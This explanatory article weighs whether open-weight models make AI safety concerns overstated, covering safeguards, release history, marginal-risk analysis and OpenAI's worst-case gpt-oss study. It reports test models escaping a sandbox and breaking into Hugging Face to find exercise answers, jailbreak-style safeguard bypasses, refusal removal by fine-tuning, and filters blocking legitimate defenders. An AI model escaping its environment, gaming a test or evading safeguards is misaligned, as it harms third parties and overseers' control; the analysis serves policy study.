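# Whether AI safety concerns are overstated when capability is spreading through open-source models

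## What open-weight models are and what the dispute is about

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat website. The most capable models, known as the frontier, have so far been closed, but the best open-weight models now follow within months.

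That short delay has started an argument about AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI. People might misuse a system, for example to break into computers or build a biological weapon, or its operators might lose control of it. Much of the effort focuses on a few companies with closed models. Some observers conclude from the spread of open-weight models that this effort is misdirected, or that the concern behind it is overstated. Others think the spread makes it more urgent to test models for dangerous abilities before everyone has access to those abilities.

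### Weights, and the machines that run them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. The weights are the numbers inside that function. Training sets them, at great expense, and they hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the weights from the training data and the code. Someone with only the weights can run and change the model but could not rebuild it. Most developers withhold the rest, so the popular label "open-source" overstates what they share. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable releases with the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, and finds that none includes the information about training data that the definition requires. Some models are fully open, such as one that a Swiss public consortium released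 with its weights, data and training code.

A person who has the weights can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This costs far less than the original training. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That article is a Chinese news summary of a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. Further training can change a model greatly. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to the later training. Those gains include a score that more than doubled on tests of writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a software flaw to gain unauthorised access.

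Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. The computer has to keep all the model's parameters in memory, so it needs roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. The actual files are larger because some parameters take more than four bits, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured them at 1.56 terabytes. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. That saves computation but little memory, since different tokens need different parameters.

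K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen B200 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100 chips, which rent for a total of $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. K3 is too large for a home computer, but many companies, universities and criminal groups could afford that rent. GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That is little more than two bits per parameter, so the figure must be for a heavily compressed copy.

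Download totals are a poor guide to how many people run models near the frontier. Among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to an earlier Hugging Face survey cited in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. But people can use large open models without owning the hardware, because hosting companies run them and charge by use. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* reports that Chinese open-weight models took seven of the top ten places by use in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services.

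### Safeguards before and after release

A safeguard is anything that stops or detects misuse of a model. The developer of a closed model can combine several safeguards, most of which depend on every request passing through the developer's own computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, describes how publishing a model's weights affects these safeguards.

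| Safeguard | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | They come with the weights, but users can often remove them by fine-tuning |
| Request filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers | They work only where a host chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse across its accounts | It ends for private copies |
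| Bans | The developer closes an abuser's account | They end, since a private copy needs no account |
| Limited access | Only vetted customers can use the riskiest models | It ends on the day of release |
| Repair and withdrawal | The developer fixes weak safeguards or takes the model offline | They end, since old copies keep working |

Filters visibly affect closed models. Moonshot AI compared K3 with its rivals on 80 programming tasks, some of them on cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, refused one task, and the system passed 13 others to a weaker fallback model that handles sensitive requests. A cyber filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught ten tasks.

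A company that hosts an open model can run the same kind of filter, and Z.ai can ban people from its own paid service. But neither can impose these measures on every other host or see what happens on a private machine. Trained refusals are the only safeguard inside the model file, and they are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, the testers tried again a few times until it complied. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meant fine-tuning accidentally weakened this training without anyone noticing.

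### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument over whether to publish model weights predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version, citing the risk of automated disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 1,900 times as many.

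In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted a copy online for anyone to download. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, that July under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The licence terms have proved a weak control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military uses that the terms expressly forbade.

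On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1, OpenAI's closed model for step-by-step reasoning. After that, Chinese developers led open-weight development. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026 under a licence that permits almost any use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The weights of Kimi K3 followed on 27 July. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

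Z.ai brought back the staged release with GLM-5.3, but over two weeks rather than the nine months OpenAI had taken with GPT-2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the delay on 14 August because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners had access during those two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release, and it published the weights on 28 August. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, a lasting restriction that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts with Z.ai's temporary one. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) recorded the release of a successor to Kimi K3 in early November.

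### Benefits that both sides grant

People who worry about open weights rarely deny that they are useful. AISI describes their release as a persistent and irreversible risk when a model has dangerous abilities, but it also lists their benefits. An organisation can keep its data on its own machines, which matters to a hospital or a law firm, and can rely on a model that no supplier will alter or discontinue. Open models also cost less, and 凤凰网 puts the leading ones at about a tenth of the price of closed models in some uses.

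Open weights help researchers because some safety work, including some of AISI's, requires direct access to the weights. Other researchers need a model that will discuss attacks. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some closed developers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study offence find it much harder to get. Hugging Face had a similar problem in the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions got in the way, so it turned to GLM-5.2.

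The dispute is also about power, because if the best models are all closed, a few companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this worry with Hall, and *China Focus* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, makes the same criticism of Western companies. Open weights reduce the problem but don't remove it, since only a few firms can afford to train a model the size of K3, and those who run it still need a lot of expensive hardware.

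### Three claims in the word "overstated"

Someone who calls AI safety concerns overstated because capability is spreading may mean any of three things:

- **Small danger:** the harm that AI could do is minor.
- **Futility:** the harm may be serious, but measures on a few closed developers do not reduce it.
- **Excessive cost:** those measures do more damage than they prevent.

Let *D* be the harm that would occur without any measures, *R* the part of that harm prevented by measures on closed developers, and *C* the cost of those measures on the same scale. The small-danger claim is that *D* is low, the futility claim is that *R* is close to zero, and the excessive-cost claim is that *C* is greater than *R*. *R* cannot exceed *D*, because measures cannot prevent more harm than would occur without them. So if the danger is small, the measures cannot prevent much harm, and if they prevent almost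 none, any substantial cost is too high.

The danger can be large even if safeguards do little to reduce it. Suppose that criminals with AI would carry out 100 serious break-ins a year, and that the safeguards on closed models stop only five because the other 95 attackers switch to an open model. The safeguards have nearly failed, but 95 break-ins still happen. A rule could also prevent half of the break-ins and still do more harm than good if it kept defenders from using the same tools.

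Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models, and asks, "What's the alternative?" In arguing that restrictions would be futile, he assumes that malicious people exist and that capable models would help them. The spread of such models is therefore no evidence that the danger is small. It makes any dangerous ability a greater threat, because more people have it and fewer safeguards restrict them.

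Even if safeguards on a closed model become futile once an open model matches it, they can work until then. 凤凰网 puts that lag at two to five months on some tests. Whether the delay is worth much depends on how defenders use it.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies published an open letter about open-weight models. Their main complaint was that "premature restrictions" on these models would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", as quoted in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Someone could agree with that warning and still think the danger is serious.

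Most of the companies in this dispute have a financial interest in its outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and cheap open rivals take customers from them. Nvidia and its rival AMD sell chips that can run large open models such as Kimi K3, and many of the open models Nvidia publishes are tuned to its own hardware. Z.ai gives away its weights but charges for a hosted service, so a much-discussed release also brings in business. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists coding plans for GLM-5.2 at $12.60 to $112 a month.

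Their public positions are less predictable than their interests. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. Yet OpenAI, which had not signed the letter at first, later did so, as TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported. Anthropic did not sign, but within days it also publicly opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

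## The view that rules for a few closed developers miss the spread

The argument that such rules are futile starts from the fact that someone refused by one model can try another. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, applied this to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. "Just because Mythos is not available, open models are available anyhow," Huang argued in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone and to make it safe through testing and quick repairs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, quotes Huang's view that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

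Other people have supplied the steps between Huang's remark and a conclusion about policy. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can confine the know-how. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and rich companies and states can afford the computing, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).
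2. Open-weight models soon match closed ones. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, quoted in Wired's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (2026), expected rivals to match Anthropic's best models within months, with open-source models taking slightly longer.
3. Attackers ignore the rules. They can break the terms of a licence, and they can turn to an open model when a closed one refuses.
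4. Defenders obey the rules, and they need good tools. The companies behind the July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argue that defenders who face attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability.
5. Rules for a few closed developers therefore prevent little harm and weaken defence. Governments should instead make the targets of attack harder to damage, whichever model an attacker uses.

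This combines the futility claim with the excessive-cost claim: restrictions fail to stop attackers, and they hamper defenders.

Both sides of the debate expect capabilities to spread. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for probing dangerous abilities, told Wired in April 2026 that people should prepare for abilities like those of Mythos to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months. Anthropic still gave the model only to defenders at first, through Project Glasswing. The letter's signers acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed the letter by 2 August.

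### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to restrictions. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including licences for developers, export controls and bans on open weights. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working.

They argue first that refusals are a limited safeguard because whether a request is harmful depends on what the person will do with the answer, and the model often has no information about that. For example, a thief planning a phishing attack, which uses deceptive emails to steal passwords, might use AI to search public profiles, choose targets and draft a persuasive message. Each of these steps has innocent uses, and a request for one persuasive email could come from a thief or a marketer. If the developer makes the model strict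 enough to refuse the thief, it will refuse the marketer too. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training, by contrast, work against phishing no matter who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against other kinds of misuse to be outside the model too. They propose screening orders for dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons, and finding and repairing software flaws sooner to guard against hacking.

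Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but it had a physical bottleneck, since a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent in AI. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models, and go further as training became cheaper.

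Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks advanced chips are a bottleneck. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest measure on which reasonable people can differ, but they doubt that the controls keep dangerous abilities from the public. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because chips may decide which country reaches a capability first, but a developer a few months behind can still publish its weights.

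Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if safety depends on a few companies keeping their weights secret, one theft can undo it. And if many applications rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Huang made the same point to Axios, warning against "one single point of attack". This is a good reason to want many different models, but they need not be open, since several competing closed models would also spread the risk. A very popular open model can itself become a shared point of failure. The many variants of Alibaba's Qwen, for instance, may share weaknesses inherited from a few parent models.

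The best historical evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed strange inputs to other software until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders adopted them as standard tools and could often use them better because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were still rough. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved, and government action might have reduced the damage. The precedent supports long-run confidence, but it also suggests that the first months after a new attack tool spreads can be damaging.

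The two computer scientists put the gain from restrictions at a few months at most. They accept that limited access might help in the short run, and think that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They favor openness in a world where people remain in control of AI, but write that it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

Resilience also has a practical weakness, because much of it does not exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking. Protecting them takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the federal government has done little of this so far. An order to one AI company, by contrast, needs only a decision by the executive branch. Dropping the rules for closed developers would not in itself make a hospital's computers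 safer, so the case for dropping them depends partly on whether better defences would follow.

Amodei objects for a different reason. He doubts that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects it to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence would take years.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

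In June 2026 the US government imposed an unusually severe restriction on a closed developer, and a strong open-weight model came out within days. The timing makes this a strong example for people who argue that restricting closed developers is futile, but the details support only part of their argument.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of security partners, while Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June the company received an order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's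 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. The government did not publish the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

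Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but many independent specialists also thought the order was a mistake. More than a hundred of them, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the Commerce secretary to lift it, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Defenders also use the newest models to see what attackers will soon be able to do. One security researcher told Axios, for *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, that restrictions on American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate this.

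Nolan reports in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to its paying subscribers on 13 June. The weights followed on 16 June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Four days after the order, anyone in the world could download a capable Chinese model, while Anthropic's best models were unavailable even to Americans. The order did not cause the release, since training such a model takes much longer than a few days.

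GLM-5.2 also did not replace what the order had removed. CAISI compared the models on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the test's goals, while Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic had given to its partners in April, achieved 57% with its external filters switched off. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

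The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, had confirmed the decision. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to future models for testing.

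The episode supports the futility argument on one narrow point. The government acted against an ability that an open model already had, so the order could not have kept that ability from attackers, and it deprived defenders of two good models in the meantime. But the Amazon technique had not unlocked the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and no open model had those, so the safeguards on them still served a purpose. Anthropic could also take its model offline and strengthen the filter, which Z.ai can no longer do with GLM-5.2. Anthropic objected to this order but not to regulation in general, and its statement of 12 June supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

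### The breach at Hugging Face

The breach at Hugging Face is a more concrete example of restrictions hampering defenders. In July 2026, the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then captured credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole operation in many thousands of actions, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

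The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse it. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name these models, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted, but DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

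Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to reconstruct the timeline of the attack, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company's systems.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype on hacking exercises, with their refusals reduced so it could measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, and used the flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the exercises. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed the incident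 mainly to the prototype.

This is good evidence that a filter can fail a legitimate defender during an emergency. It is much weaker evidence that safeguards cannot stop attackers, because the models responsible were closed and their developer had reduced the safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya nevertheless concludes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that such safeguards "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". That is fair where the threat is an accident inside a laboratory, since filters on customers do not protect against it, but a criminal with an ordinary account does face the filters.

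Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. OpenAI instead admitted the company to its trusted access programme for security work. If closed developers approved enough defenders in advance, they could keep their filters for everyone else while hindering fewer defenders. A small firm that had never applied would still face the filters during an attack, and an open model would still be the quicker solution.

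Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a broader lesson than his company's disclosure did, saying in OpenAI's announcement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and calling for every defender to have broad access to AI. He had earlier suggested, on Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), that being called too dangerous may be good marketing for frontier companies. Delangue also believes that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He objected that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Hugging Face was an unusually well-equipped victim because it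 had specialists and spare hardware.

### How much a safeguard can delay misuse

Neither episode measures how many attacks a safeguard on a closed model prevents. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose that a certain kind of attack needs a certain level of capability. A closed model reaches that level first, and an open-weight model reaches it *L* months later, so *L* is the lag. Attackers would carry out *h* of these attacks a month if a model helped them freely, and the safeguards on closed models stop a share *s* of them. Attackers choose the least guarded model that is good enough for the job. Until the open model arrives, they have to get past a closed developer's safeguards. Once it arrives, they switch. The safeguards therefore prevent this many attacks:

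*R* = *s* × *h* × *L*

If there are ten attempted attacks a month, safeguards that stop 80% of them would prevent 32 attacks over a lag (*L*) of four months. That is about 13% of the 240 attacks that would otherwise occur over two years. With a lag of twelve months, the safeguards would prevent 96 attacks, or 40%. If an open model is already good enough, *L* is zero and the safeguards prevent nothing, as with the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

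A safeguard, then, delays attackers' access to any one ability. But new abilities keep appearing, and each is delayed in turn. As long as open models lag behind closed ones, good safeguards can keep attackers several months behind the best models, even though every ability eventually reaches them. The delay is more useful if defenders spend it repairing the flaws that attackers will soon be able to find. Those repairs also prevent attacks after the open model arrives, a benefit the formula leaves out.

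A filter that blocks legitimate security work burdens defenders for as long as it stays in place, even after an open model has caught up and attackers have switched to it. After the Hugging Face breach, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". The formula supports his position on those tasks, and closed developers could relax their filters as open models improve. It gives no reason to lift limits on tasks that open models still fail, and CAISI's results suggest that there were many such tasks in June.

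The formula leaves out the money and effort it takes to switch to an open model. A large open model needs expensive hardware or a hosting company, and a host can run its own filters. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals make misuse somewhat harder for casual attackers. A few of these attackers will give up before they rent a server, so a safeguard still has a little effect after the lag ends.

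The lag may depend on what closed developers do. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which costs much less than starting from scratch. Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, a closed developer could lengthen the lag for many abilities at once by stopping large-scale copying of its outputs. How much longer the lag would become is uncertain, and companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Michael Kratsios, another White House adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 through distillation, while the signers of the July letter defend distillation as a normal research method.

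### Attackers under observation

The calculation treats attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards the same as attackers who have an open model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that their positions are very different, because an attacker who tricks a closed model into helping leaves a record on the developer's computers. If somebody discovers the abuse later, that record can reveal the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe compares this to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and thinks the risk of exposure helped limit attackers' use of AI agents before GLM-5.2.

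Saxe expected that an attacker could trivially fine-tune that model to accept any request, and could run it privately on eight H200 chips in a warehouse. Attackers may not need the fine-tuning for some work. GLM-5.2, with its trained refusals in place, refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it.

Saxe's point weakens the futility argument, because a closed model can discourage misuse even when its refusals fail. But it also counts against very tight restrictions, because attackers who cannot use closed models at all have more reason to move to private machines, where defenders cannot see them. Saxe agrees and wants the best models to spread quickly among defenders and the companies that supply them, even if some attackers also get access to closed models. Saxe thought it made no sense to shut down Mythos, whose developer had staff looking for misuse around the clock, just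 as GLM-5.2 became available to everyone.

Huang and Saxe both want more people to have Mythos, but they disagree about open models. Huang thinks openness makes AI more secure because outsiders can inspect the models and build defences. Saxe regards a near-frontier open model as the greater emergency because attackers can use it unseen.

Saxe does not count how many attackers avoided closed models or how many later changed to open ones, but attackers do have a clear motive to change. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon explained in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that criminals used to buy stolen accounts and tricks for evading refusals, and can now download GLM-5.2 instead. Another researcher in the same article cautioned that many of the AI-generated exploits found in real use were still poor, and that attackers' skill at using AI on a large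 scale had not caught up with their ambitions. For attackers like these, *h* is small whichever model they choose, so a safeguard has little to prevent until they learn to use the tools better.

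## The view that open models add little danger

A release can put a dangerous tool in everyone's hands and still change little, if people could already do the same harm by other means. This is the marginal-risk argument, the most careful form of the claim that open-weight models pose a small danger. Marginal risk is what a release adds to the danger that existing tools and models already create:

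marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The marginal-risk argument is that attackers gain little from one particular model, because web search, older software or another model would serve them almost as well. Someone who calls restrictions futile can therefore accept that attackers gain a great deal from AI. The total danger may still be high, just as a city with a hundred gun shops may be dangerous even though one more shop would add little danger.

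### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method. Narayanan, who later argued with Kapoor for resilience, was one of the co-authors. The method has six steps, adapted from the way security specialists analyse threats. Applied to AI-written phishing, they run as follows:

1. Identify the threat. A low-skilled criminal plans a scam and has an open model write an email tailored to each victim.
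2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals sent tailored emails before these models existed, so an analyst needs to know how often the emails worked and what they cost the victims.
3. List the existing defences, such as the filters in email services and operating systems.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model adds danger if it gets more messages past the filters, or deceives more readers, than human writers and closed models do.
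5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They might use AI to recognise scams, for example.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as the assumption that writing the emails was what held criminals back.

The danger an open model adds can depend on how much of an attack's cost it removes. If writing makes up 5% of the cost of a phishing campaign, a model that writes for free cuts the cost by only 5%. If writing makes up 80%, the criminal can run five campaigns for the price of one. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about disinformation, where running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs far more than producing the text.

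They then checked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. For example, Hazell's 2023 study of phishing described the attacker clearly but did not examine how open models could get around the defences in email services and operating systems. Such gaps do not make a study wrong, as the paper acknowledges, but a study with these gaps cannot show on its own that open models have increased the risk. The gaps also do not show that the risk is low. Overall, the paper found that research could not yet establish whether open models increase the risk for most kinds of misuse.

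Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves, and the opposite results show that their method has no built-in bias towards openness. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers, the researchers knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way, and defenders could run the same searches with better access to their own systems. But the researchers found a considerable marginal risk from non-consensual sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person and run them on a laptop or phone, and the resulting images had already harmed many people.

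The low rating for software flaws explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. All three assumptions seemed reasonable in February 2024, when the paper's example of an open model was Llama 2 spotting a simple memory error that ChatGPT also spotted. The assumptions about access and the balance are much weaker now, because closed models refused to help Hugging Face during a break-in and GLM-5.2 can do part of the work of building a browser exploit. The 2024 rating therefore needs a new analysis before anyone relies on it today.

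Even a complete analysis would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model, because the method does not compare the benefits of a release with its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests, but people can learn little from that about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

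The researchers, all at OpenAI, imagined a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained one version to excel at biology and another at hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

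| Test | Specially trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Expert consensus scored 80% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the expert score of 54% |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from all three | Above the expert score of about 20% |
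| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher | Experts set the comparison score |
| Four biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Not part of the average |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared | No measured human score |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | No measured human score |

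*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on the know-how test, rather than one point ahead. The two models are nearly tied by either figure.

The extra training raised many of the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It did little for hacking, where the original model had never refused the tasks and mostly failed through mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on somebody else's live network would attract attention.

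Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had placed o3 below that level, and gpt-oss generally scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. When Wallace and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they described the net new harm as limited.

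The comparison with other open models is the best evidence for that conclusion, because an attacker could already download them. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence, because the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals that the public could not get. The researchers used it to represent what an attacker might extract by tricking the ordinary version. If o3's safeguards worked even moderately well, an open model slightly less capable than o3 could still give attackers something new. For hacking, the study had no open model to compare with, so the case for release depended on gpt-oss being poor at it.

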